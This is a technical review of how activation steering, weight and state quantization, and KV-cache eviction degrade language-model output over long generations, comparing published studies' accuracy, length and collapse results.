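RepE derives its vector from the main direction in which the two sets of activations differ. Linear-AcT transforms activations in several layers. CCS, the researchers' own method, first removes from the vector any directions along which unrelated concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary.

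This is the clearest evidence that steering can fail late. The settings stayed the same throughout and the unsteered model remained fully fluent, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. A third of CAA's replies were already not fluent at the start, and Xenos and colleagues attribute its later collapse to repetition loops. CCS is more worrying for a tester because it started at 98% fluency, which would pass almost any single-turn check, but by the end about one reply in six failed.

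The test made loops more likely because the model always chose the most probable token, with no penalty for repetition. Once a conversation began to repeat itself, there was no random variation to break the loop. The inventors of CCS ran the comparison between methods, so its results also deserve some caution. Two weaker methods stayed almost perfectly fluent but expressed the concept in fewer than 10% of replies, so fluency alone doesn't show that a method steers well.

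Herbster and colleagues saw a milder decline in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They used steering settings close to the best ones from single-turn tests, and a second copy of the model played the user. Under uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token, coherence fell over ten turns in which the model was supposed to comfort a distressed person, but did not fall over five turns of questions about a concealed failure. The model also repeated sentences and phrases most under uniform steering in both scenarios. Unsteered conversations also become more repetitive as they get longer, but steering increased the effect.

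Their two alternatives change an activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary between, for instance, honest and dishonest text. One moves it to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the boundary. Both kept coherence steady for all ten turns, and reflection produced the least repetition. Selective steering may do better partly because it steers less strongly. In the single-turn test, uniform steering scored 78 for compassion, while the selective methods scored 75 and 71.

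### How strength and length can trade places

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at ICML in 2026, distinguishes two ways Llama 3.1 8B Instruct breaks down under contrastive activation addition (CAA). In repetition collapse the output loops, and in truncation collapse it ends early. Across seven behaviours relevant to alignment, collapse could set in abruptly, and steering strength alone didn't determine when. The risk also depended on the behaviour and on whether steering pushed the model toward it or away from it.

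The study also found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while keeping the steering effective, so at least some of the harm must come from steering later tokens. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) similarly reports, in experiments on steering verb tense and aspect, that late or extended steering can make the output change topic or degenerate.

Those later additions may not be needed. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) varied how long the steering lasted in the model OLMo 3 7B. For each duration, it used the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. Brief steering kept most of the control, and longer steering added a little more but reduced capability further. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of the prompt, and the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further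 steering. Refusal is a favourable case because the first word almost determines the rest, but brief steering also affected how the model formatted its final answer after reasoning.

Common benchmarks can miss a collapse. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, toward personas such as "evil", "humorous" and "sycophantic". Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% even at steering strengths that made the models' open-ended answers incoherent. The one exception was a persona that made the model invent facts. Perplexity did not reliably track the collapse, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after the answers had become incoherent.

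The format of the test may explain much of this. Izawa and colleagues steered only response tokens, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so the vector may act on very few tokens. Herbster and colleagues also steered the prompt, and uniform steering did lower MMLU scores at their chosen settings. A stable score on a benchmark with one-letter answers is therefore weak evidence that steering holds up over long outputs.

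Izawa and colleagues did not vary the length of the output. The failures they saw depended on the strength and direction of steering. Coherence fell at lower strengths when they steered the model toward an extreme persona than when they steered it away. Applying the steering vector to only three attention heads, small components within one layer, greatly reduced the loss of coherence.

A failure at high steering strength and a late failure could still have the same cause. In the earlier model of stored error, each step adds δ and keeps a fixed fraction of the old error. For example, that fraction could be 0.999, with the output breaking down when the total error reaches 100.

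| Error added per token (δ) | Level at which the error would settle | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Around token 105 |
| 0.11 | 110 | Around token 2,400 |
| 0.09 | 90 | Never |

A researcher who tests a range of steering strengths on 256-token outputs will reject any that add more than about 0.44 per token and conclude that the rest are safe. But those that add between 0.1 and 0.44 will fail later. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a strength tuned on a single reply might fail over 20 replies, and why a modest reduction in strength can prevent the failure entirely rather than just delay it.

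### A test of whether edits add up

*VERS* provides the best evidence against steering damage accumulating over a long output. Its vector reduces how often a reasoning model rechecks its work, and the method adds it only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of tokens. At the standard setting, the added vector has the same magnitude as the activation, and an answer receives about 36 edits, all of which remain in the KV cache. *VERS* cites Kang and colleagues' finding that edits at every token made output incoherent after a few turns, and examines whether its own sparser edits do the same.

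In one check, the effect of steering was measured by paragraph position. Without steering, about 40% to 47% of paragraphs after the fifth began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". With steering, the share was at most 0.5% at every position up to the 50th paragraph. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on. Adding a random vector of the same length in the same places left the model's rate of doubt almost unchanged.

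The other check separated the effect of the cache from the effect of the text. The researcher ran 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. Because the text was identical in both runs, any difference in the predicted probabilities had to come from the edits. Right after a steered break, the vector changed the probability of the next token by a factor of several hundred, as intended. For all other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache, the median ratio of the two runs' probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

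This is strong evidence that the effects of these edits didn't build up over answers averaging 2,400 tokens. It is less reassuring for very long answers, where rare events matter most. Thirty of the 1.9 million tokens, or about one in 63,000, had become more than ten times as likely. Most of them were probably harmless, but at that rate an output of 100,000 tokens would contain one or two. The measurement is also teacher-forced, so it can't show what the model would have written after choosing a different token.

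The method made the models less accurate on difficult problems. On 128 competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 3.2, 5.4 and 5.6 points in the models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On the easier MATH-500 set, the smallest model's accuracy did not fall at the lowest difficulty level but fell by 8.2 points at the highest.

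*VERS* suggests that this pattern arises because harder problems need more of the checks that the vector removes. Harder problems also need longer answers, so the pattern could look like damage that grows with length. The first explanation fits the results better because the edits changed later tokens so little, but the experiments don't isolate it. Random vectors of the same strength caused no measurable loss on MATH-500, so the loss there comes from what this vector does and not merely from disturbing the model repeatedly.

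Steering too strongly caused more obvious failures. At its standard setting, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts at the competition problems. The largest model used a strength of 1.5. At a strength of 2, it ran to the token limit in 39% of attempts, which *VERS* attributes to loops.

### Steering that stops working

A steered model can also return to its original task while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them toward something unrelated at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

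Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The count excludes answers that returned to the subject without an explicit correction. Restarts were most common at moderate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetition.

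Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. An unsteered copy of the model, given the off-topic opening, tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded when it tried. The steered model tried in 2% to 3% of matched cases and succeeded in about half of those attempts. Steering therefore seems to weaken self-correction.

After a restart, on-topic text helped the steered model stay on topic. Its continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic words explain about half of the improvement after a correction, but they don't know what explains the rest.

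When steering is used as a safety measure, a return to the original behaviour is a failure, and a test that scored only fluency would miss it. The long tests give little sign that steering generally wears off, however. In the 20-turn conversations, models steered with CAA and CCS expressed the target concepts about as often at the end as at the beginning, while the written instruction became less effective. The *VERS* vector was just as effective at the 50th paragraph. In the Conrad experiment, text produced with static steering followed the planned storm about equally well in runs of every length, although the probe used to measure this can misclassify some degenerate text as weather.

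### Which forms fail late

Steering at every token is the only form with a documented late failure, meaning that quality fell as the output got longer while the settings stayed fixed. For the other forms, the known failures come from steering too strongly, or nobody has established when they begin.

| Form of steering | Longest relevant test | Failure over length | Failure at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
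| CAA at every generated token | 20 turns, up to 6,000 tokens (Xenos and colleagues) | Yes, severe | Yes |
| CCS at every generated token | The same test | Yes, moderate | Not separated from length |
| Uniform steering of prompt and output | 10 turns (Herbster and colleagues) | Yes in one of two tests | Yes |
| Selective steering of prompt and output | 10 turns (Herbster and colleagues) | None found | Less sensitive to the setting |
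| Static steering with a moving text window | 529 steps, up to 79,000 tokens (Wei and colleagues) | More failures than without steering, timing unknown | Yes |
| A vector at paragraph breaks | About 2,400 tokens per answer (*VERS*) | No build-up found | Yes, loops |

Early-token steering is the most promising method for long outputs because the software stops adding the vector before the model generates most of the text. However, the effect might not last through a long run, and the studies that recommend this method don't measure the effect over thousands of turns or tokens.

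Except for some of the longest attempts at competition problems, no test that kept steered entries in the cache went far beyond a few thousand tokens per conversation or answer. The million-token test probably discarded those entries at every step. A coding agent that writes 36,000 tokens with a vector active throughout would keep them, as the conversation tests did, but its output would be far longer than any of those conversations. A steering strength that works in chat is therefore untested for such an agent.

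## What does quantization do to long reasoning?

Researchers have tested quantization on much longer outputs than they have used for steering, with limits up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, even at that length. At 2 or 3 bits, reasoning models often write several times as much and get fewer answers right. In many of the failures, the model finds the right answer but keeps reasoning. Some newer models replace much of the KV cache with a fixed-size recurrent state, and rounding that state coarsely does more damage as the output gets longer.

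### What the software rounds

A b-bit integer can take 2ᵇ values, which is 16 values at 4 bits and only 8 at 3 bits. To make the most of them, a quantizer divides the weights into small groups, often of 128, and gives each group its own scale s and offset z. It stores each weight w as an integer q, from which the software later reconstructs an approximation ŵ:

q = round(w/s + z), limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

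ŵ = s × (q − z)

If the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.8, the available values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and about 0.21 apart at 3 bits, so dropping one bit roughly doubles the typical rounding error.

Weights don't change during use, so the quantizer rounds them once and the same errors affect every token. Activations are new at each token, so the software rounds them during generation. Cache quantization rounds each key and value when the software stores it, and the model uses the rounded copy for every later token. Unlike eviction, it keeps an entry for every token. The label W4A4KV4 means 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 4-bit KV cache, while W3A16KV16 means only the weights are at low precision, in this case 3 bits.

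GPTQ and AWQ are two common methods for quantizing weights. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. AWQ rescales the most important channels so that rounding distorts them less. Both run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which errors matter. FlatQuant first evens out extreme values and can then round weights, activations and cache together.

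### Right answers that the model abandons

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tests these three methods on five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The table shows results for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

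| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning length | All errors | Overthinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (16 bits) | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens | 72 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens | 142 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, W4A4KV4 | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens | 168 | 64 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens | 265 | 139 |

In an overthinking error, the model reaches the correct solution during its reasoning but doesn't give it as the final answer. The researchers labelled some errors by hand and had GPT-5 label the rest, using a prompt that produced labels matching the human ones more than 95% of the time.

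One problem was to write the largest eight-digit binary number in base 10. The full-precision model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also worked out 255 early on, but then wrote "Wait" and raised the possibility that "eight-digit" meant something else. It tried one reading after another for about 5,500 tokens and never finished.

Overthinking accounts for 120 of the 193 errors that 3-bit AWQ added, but only 20 of the 70 that 3-bit GPTQ added. Other errors, such as wrong plans and arithmetic slips, roughly doubled under all three methods. Overthinking also caused about a quarter of the full-precision model's errors.

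These are also the worst cases. With 4-bit weights, no model lost more than 3.3 points of average accuracy across the five benchmarks, and average reasoning length grew by at most 16%. Rounding weights, activations and cache to 8 bits had less effect. Larger models were also less affected at 3 bits. With 3-bit AWQ, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 19.5 points on average and wrote two and a half times as much, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.0 points and wrote 14% more. Lotfi and colleagues never quantized the cache alone, so their results don't show how much of the W4A4KV4 damage came from the cache.

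### Where rounding changes the next word

To find out which words rounding affects, Lotfi and colleagues ran the full-precision and 3-bit AWQ models on identical text and compared their predictions at every position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the full-precision and quantized models give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

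The models disagreed most where the quantized model had written words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at digits, mathematical symbols and formatting. Disagreement also rose with the full-precision model's entropy (rank correlation 0.92), a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. If rounding adds 0.3 to one token's logit, a probability of 1% rises to about 1.3%, while a probability of 40% rises to about 47%. Rounding therefore matters most where several continuations are already plausible. Words that reopen the question tend to be among the candidates there, and were two to four times as likely to appear in the model's top 20 predictions at these high-entropy positions as elsewhere.

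To test whether these words prolong the reasoning, the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 of them at every step. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six quantized versions and all five benchmarks, this shortened reasoning by 12% to 23%, depending on the size of the penalty, with no loss of accuracy. Penalizing 50 random tokens did almost nothing. Making the 50 words more likely lengthened reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%.

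This is good evidence that such words control how long the model reasons. But the penalty reverses only part of the accuracy loss. With 3-bit AWQ on MATH-500, it cut overthinking errors from 139 to 58, but total errors fell only from 265 to 194, far above the unquantized model's 72. Reported accuracy gains for individual models are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of eight penalty sizes using the same benchmarks on which they measured the gains. The penalty, picked the same way, also raised the average accuracy of the unquantized models by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

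A fixed list doesn't suit every model. In *RATIO*, Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose about 20 tokens for each of several models and set a different penalty for each token. With 3-bit AWQ, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.9% to 40.7% and made its reasoning 51% shorter. With the fixed list, accuracy rose to 37.8% and the reasoning became 32% shorter. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the fixed list slightly lengthened the reasoning and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

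### Why an early check would pass

The failure is visible only if a test lets the model finish. A tester who stopped the binary-number problem as soon as 255 appeared would have marked the answer correct. A teacher-forced check on worked solutions could also look good, because rounding barely changes the predictions for the mathematics.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any error building up. Suppose that each time the model could stop, it reopens the question with probability r. It then reopens the question r/(1 − r) times on average. If quantization raises r from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rises from one reopening to nine, and the chance of still reasoning after 20 opportunities to stop rises from one in a million to 12%. Because r is the same at every opportunity, the model does not get worse as it continues.

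The real process may also involve some accumulation. Lotfi and colleagues sorted positions by how uncertain the model was, not by their place in the output. Having many doubts already in the output might make further doubts more likely, just as wrong sums in the history led to more wrong sums in the running-total experiment.

### A state that the software rounds at every token

Rounding errors accumulate much more clearly in models with a recurrent state, which the software has to round again after every update. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Linear-48B combine ordinary attention with layers that keep such a state as a matrix.

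Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, derive how the resulting error evolves when the inputs stay the same. If Eₜ is the error in the state after token t and εₜ is the new rounding error, then

Eₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Dₜ Eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

This is the matrix form of the earlier stored-error model, in which old errors can fade in two ways. The gate Dₜ, the model's forgetting mechanism, multiplies everything in the state by a factor between 0 and 1. The term in brackets then partly overwrites whatever the state holds in the direction of the current key kₜ, including any error there, with strength βₜ. An error persists if the gate stays close to 1 and later keys point in directions different from the error's, and otherwise it fades faster.

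If the keys have a length of at most 1, neither step can enlarge an old error, but the total error can still grow because every token adds new error. The state of Qwen3.8-27B has 2,304 units, called heads. With a 6-bit state, the quarter of heads with the longest memory accounted for 52.5% of the total squared error.

Yao and colleagues also measured the growth directly. The model read 2,048 tokens of ordinary text in a single pass, with no rounding until the end. It then read another 6,144 tokens one at a time, and the software rounded the state to 6 bits after each. Qwen's loss (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) exceeded that of the same model with an unrounded state by 0.10 over the first 256 of these tokens and by 2.10 over the last 256. Rounding therefore lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 10% at the start and by a factor of about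 eight at the end. Kimi's excess loss grew too, but only from 0.02 to 0.14.

A standard perplexity test would miss this because the model usually processes the text in one pass, and the predictions during that first pass matched those of the unrounded model. A 256-token generation test would show only the small initial loss.

The table shows the effect on Qwen's benchmark scores.

| Recurrent state | Accuracy on six short tasks | Accuracy on seven long tasks | Average output on long tasks |
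|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 87.8% | 80.6% | 6,500 tokens |
| Uniform 8 bits | 86.3% | 71.9% | 10,500 tokens |
| Uniform 6 bits | 82.5% | 45.0% | 16,200 tokens |
| Uniform 4 bits | 65.7% | 12.7% | 39,200 tokens |
| STEPQuant, about 6 bits | 87.5% | 80.6% | 6,600 tokens |

Even rounding to 8 bits, which is almost harmless for weights, lowered scores by 8.7 points on the long tasks but only 1.5 on the short ones. The short tasks are also easier and mostly multiple-choice, so length isn't the only difference between the two columns. The fixed-text measurement is better evidence of accumulation because it compares the rounded and unrounded models on the same tokens.

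Kimi failed even more severely. With a uniform 4-bit state, it got no problems right on AIME, a mathematics competition, and averaged 63,400 tokens per answer. With the 32-bit state, it got 68% right and averaged 18,900 tokens. The limit was 65,536 tokens, so at most 7% of the 4-bit outputs can have been less than half that long.

The STEPQuant method gives more bits to the parts of the state that retain information for a long time and have large rounding errors, and keeps a few of the riskiest parts at 16 bits. It also adjusts the rounding scale separately for the rows and columns of the matrix. At about 6 bits, Qwen's excess loss over the 6,144 tokens averaged just 0.001. A low-precision state therefore doesn't always fail late, but a tester can't tell whether it will from the number of bits alone.

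### Slow, or wrong?

Token caps make results like Kimi's harder to interpret. Tests count an answer that hits the cap as wrong, so a model also scores lower if it only needs more tokens to reach the same answers. Harder problems also tend to need longer answers, as in the steering tests on mathematics. Lower accuracy on long tasks can therefore come from longer reasoning, harder problems or a late breakdown.

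Quantized models can be slower without being less accurate. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3-30B to 4 bits with the simplest method, rounding each weight to the nearest available value. Across six benchmarks, the model wrote 43% more reasoning tokens on average, while its average accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.6%. They used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so the small gain means little. A tight cap on output length could have cut off the longer reasoning before the model answered, making it look less capable.

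Accuracy can also fall without the reasoning getting longer. Lotfi and colleagues found that 3-bit GPTQ reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems from 57.8% to 44.4%. The model's reasoning became slightly shorter, so a cap on output length can't explain the loss.

Changing the token limit is the most direct way to tell whether a quantized model needs more tokens or can't use them. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The full-precision model became more accurate as the limit rose. The 2-bit version wrote much more but hardly improved, so it wasn't merely slow. The short limit hid part of the damage because it also lowered the full-precision model's accuracy. A short limit can therefore understate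 the harm to a model that can't use extra tokens, though it can exaggerate the harm to one that only needs more of them.

Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish two failures that would look the same under an output cap. In a path-finding failure, the model starts repeating itself before it has produced any answer. In a commitment failure, it produces an answer but doesn't stop. Both became more common at 2 bits. To correct them, the researchers monitored the output for repeated phrases, then returned the earlier answer if there was one and restarted at full precision if there wasn't. On MATH-500, this raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.2% to 74.2%. Part of that gain came from the full-precision model, which solved some of the problems after a restart.

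This kind of failure also occurs on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 52.7% when the model was quantized to 2 bits, and it finished its reasoning only 27% of the time. Here the failure caused long outputs on problems that didn't require them.

The loops may also start fairly early. In eight combinations of model and benchmark where reasoning was unstable but still partly useful, detecting loops cut the average output from 12,222 tokens to 949. Unless that count leaves out abandoned attempts, most of the loops must have begun within about the first thousand tokens. A test capped at a few thousand tokens would be enough to catch such failures, as long as the tester recorded which outputs never finished.

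Two studies can also report different results for what looks like the same modification. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit GPTQ weights on MATH-500, Bao and colleagues report 54.0% accuracy and 24,300 tokens, while Lotfi and colleagues report 71.6% and 6,800. Bao and colleagues' cap of 65,536 tokens might explain the longer outputs, but a high cap shouldn't lower accuracy.

Calibration data is a more likely cause. Lian and colleagues found that switching the calibration data from Wikipedia text to mathematical reasoning raised a 3-bit Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut its reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. A test of one 3-bit model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were made from the same original model with the same method.

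### Quantized agents

4-bit weights often look harmless in agents too. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% at full precision, 50.9% at 4 bits and 31.4% at 3 bits. It made between seven and eight tool calls per task at all three precisions. Its reasoning was less than 1% longer at 3 bits than at 4, so the drop in score did not show up in either measure of length.

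Other results are less reassuring about 4-bit quantization. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which it lowered performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4-bit coding agents, found that final accuracy can stay the same while the agents use tools differently and fail in different ways.

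Small tests of agents can produce opposite results. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit models on 20 tasks in which tools temporarily failed. For one model, the 8-bit version's recovery rate ranged from 35 percentage points above the 4-bit version's to 50 points below it, depending on the prompt.

The clearest case of hidden damage comes from simulated customer service. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each version of their models through 456 conversations per subject area. When they reduced Gemma-4-31B's weights to 4 bits, its success rate on telecom problems fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The full-precision model made nearly all of these mistakes too, but less often.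 Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and subject area.

The score stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered before using them up. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Allowing errors thus has the opposite effect to a tight token cap, because failures add extra work instead of lowering the score.

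These conversations were short, with a median of about 16 agent turns. The 4-bit model made about 3.6 calls to missing tools per conversation, and the full-precision model made about 1.4. If those rates held in conversations three times as long and the limit stayed at ten, the 4-bit model would average about 11 such calls, which is over the limit, and the full-precision model about four.

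## Do compressed caches and pruned weights fail late?

Compressed caches can fail late, sometimes at a position that can be calculated in advance. Methods that delete cache entries while the model writes have no effect until the cache reaches a set size, so a test that ends sooner measures only the unmodified model. Past that point, models often write more, and under heavy compression they get fewer answers right. Pruned models tend to get stuck repeating text, which can start within 200 tokens in ordinary prose. But pruned reasoning models can also reach the right answer and then fail to stop.

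### Deleting once and deleting throughout

Prompt compression happens once, after the model reads the prompt and before it writes its answer. The software deletes some of the stored keys and values, and the model answers using the rest. A long answer has more chances to need a missing fact than a short one, but the software deletes nothing more as the model writes. Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongFlow* that this kind of compression also saves little memory when the model writes most of the text itself.

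For long reasoning, engineers therefore use eviction during decoding, in which the software keeps deleting entries as the model writes. *Random Attention* (2026) sets out the usual scheme. The cache holds K entries plus a buffer for the most recent ones. Whenever the buffer fills, the software scores every entry outside it, keeps the K highest and deletes the others for good. A well-known method called H2O scores entry i by all the attention it has received so far:

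sᵢ = αᵢ(i) + αᵢ(i + 1) + … + αᵢ(t)

where αᵢ(t) is the attention weight that token t gives to entry i. Sparse attention is less risky because it reads only some entries at each step but keeps them all in memory, so the model can return to an entry it has ignored for thousands of tokens.

Compressing a cache is difficult because nobody knows which entries the model will need. Song, Jo and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Path Compression* that a generated token can look unimportant at one point and become crucial later. *AvoKV-E* (2026) adds that a method that scores an entry too soon can treat it as useless only because the model has not read it yet. Longer outputs involve more rounds of deletion, so this error has more chances to occur.

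The settings determine when the first deletion happens. Song and colleagues' method, RPC, waits for P new tokens plus a window of 32, then keeps a quarter of the P tokens. In their main test, P was 4,096, so the first deletion came after 4,128 tokens. A test of this version on 4,000-token outputs would end before any deletion, so it would test only the unmodified model.

RPC's cache grows with the output, but many methods fix the cache size, so the same setting compresses longer outputs more. A cache of 4,096 entries can hold half of an 8,192-token output but only 11% of a 36,000-token one. With a fixed cache, readers need both the cache size and the output length to tell how strong the compression was.

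### Losing the first tokens

The simplest eviction rule is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent entries. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues reported that a model with such a window works well until the window drops the first few tokens of the text, and then fails abruptly. This can happen even when those tokens carry no important meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, and models learn to put attention they don't need elsewhere on the first tokens, which are called attention sinks.

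A formula from Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, helps explain why the loss is so damaging. If a head's output is o, and the software deletes entries that held a share A of its attention and contributed R to the output, the new output is

o′ = (o − R) / (1 − A)

with everything else held fixed. If A is 0.05, the remaining entries count for about 5% more than before. If A is 0.9, as it might be for a sink, they count for ten times as much, and the head suddenly passes on material it had almost ignored.

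This is the clearest real example of the break described earlier, because the hazard from losing the sinks is zero until the text is longer than the window.

The remedy, called StreamingLLM, was to always keep the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. Four of the six prompt-compression methods that Hwang and colleagues compared also explicitly protect the sinks. Some later models address the problem in their design. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have a learned term in the attention formula that can absorb surplus attention without any stored token.

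Eviction can cause failures even when the sinks are protected. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small fraction of stored values are abnormally large, and that deleting them sends reasoning models into repetitive loops. So even if most of the cache can be removed with little harm, deleting a few particular entries can still make the model fail.

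### Smaller caches and longer answers

In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how eviction changes the length of reasoning. They kept about 25% of the cache using R-KV, which is designed for reasoning models and favours entries that are important and not redundant. The table shows their results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Accuracy, full cache → R-KV | Average tokens, full cache → R-KV |
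|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 88.1% → 87.5% | 1,068 → 2,123 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 87.8% → 89.0% | 3,269 → 4,538 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 43.3% → 20.0% | 9,784 → 9,751 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.8% → 88.9% | 1,201 → 1,551 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 83.8% → 61.0% | 4,410 → 7,892 |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 26.7% | 11,170 → 13,228 |

On MATH-500, outputs grew by 38.8% for the Qwen model and 79.0% for the Llama model. The Qwen model was slower but no less accurate, while the Llama model also lost 22.8 points of accuracy. On GSM8K, both models kept nearly all their accuracy, so a tester who used only easy problems and recorded only scores would have noticed almost nothing. Output length isn't a dependable warning either, since the Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by more than half with no increase in length, although that test has only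 30 problems.

A few runaway outputs don't explain the longer averages. At the 25% rate, 399 of the 500 MATH-500 problems (79.8%) had longer outputs than with the full cache, the highest share at any rate tested. The share stayed above half at every rate from 15% to 40%, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the model samples its tokens, chance alone would make about half of the outputs longer.

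Other tests also found longer outputs. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports that R-KV produced 40% more tokens than the full cache when it kept 4,096 entries and 69% more when it kept 2,048. Outputs hit the length limit 32% of the time with the larger cache and 56% of the time with the smaller one. *SkipKV* (2025) found longer outputs at every cache size it tested, and suggests that the model has to derive or check results again because only fragments of its earlier reasoning remain. If so, the problem could get worse as the output continues, because the repeated work fills the cache and triggers further deletions.

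### Does a longer test change the ranking?

Hwang and colleagues compared six eviction methods with output limits of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They left the prompt's cache intact and compressed the cache of generated tokens every 512 tokens, so an output could go through up to four times as many rounds of compression under the highest limit as under the lowest. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost on MATH-500 when the cache of generated tokens was about one-twelfth of its normal size. Each loss is relative to the full cache under the same limit.

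| Method | What it uses to rank entries | Loss at 2,048 | Loss at 4,096 | Loss at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues' method | Estimated effect on next-token probabilities | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| R-KV | Importance and redundancy | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| CAOTE | Estimated effect on the attention output | 14.4 | 19.5 | 20.8 |
| Expected Attention | Predicted future attention | 16.0 | 20.7 | 22.6 |
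| SnapKV | Recent attention | 19.0 | 25.7 | 27.7 |
| PyramidKV | Recent attention, with a different budget for each layer | 19.9 | 26.5 | 28.3 |

The ranking was the same at all three limits, so the shortest test would have been enough to choose a method but not to estimate the loss. As the limit rose, the loss grew by almost half for SnapKV and shrank slightly for the two best methods. SnapKV's loss also grew on the distilled Qwen-7B model, from 16.8 to 25.4 points. Milder compression led to much smaller losses. With the cache at half its normal size, SnapKV lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 0.8 points at the lowest limit and 1.5 at the highest.

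Something besides late failure may have contributed to these figures. As the limit rose, SnapKV's accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 60.8% to 55.2%. A higher limit alone shouldn't lower accuracy, because an answer the model completes within 2,048 tokens would be the same under any higher limit. Perhaps the strength of the compression depended on the limit, or the grader accepted answers from unfinished outputs that the model would later have abandoned. The widening gap is still consistent with accumulating damage, but it doesn't show when the damage began.

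Even the best method in the table estimates only how a deletion would change the model's predictions at the last few positions. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that later tokens may amplify or dampen the effect. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) also calls eviction during decoding a more stringent test than prompt compression, because early errors can accumulate.

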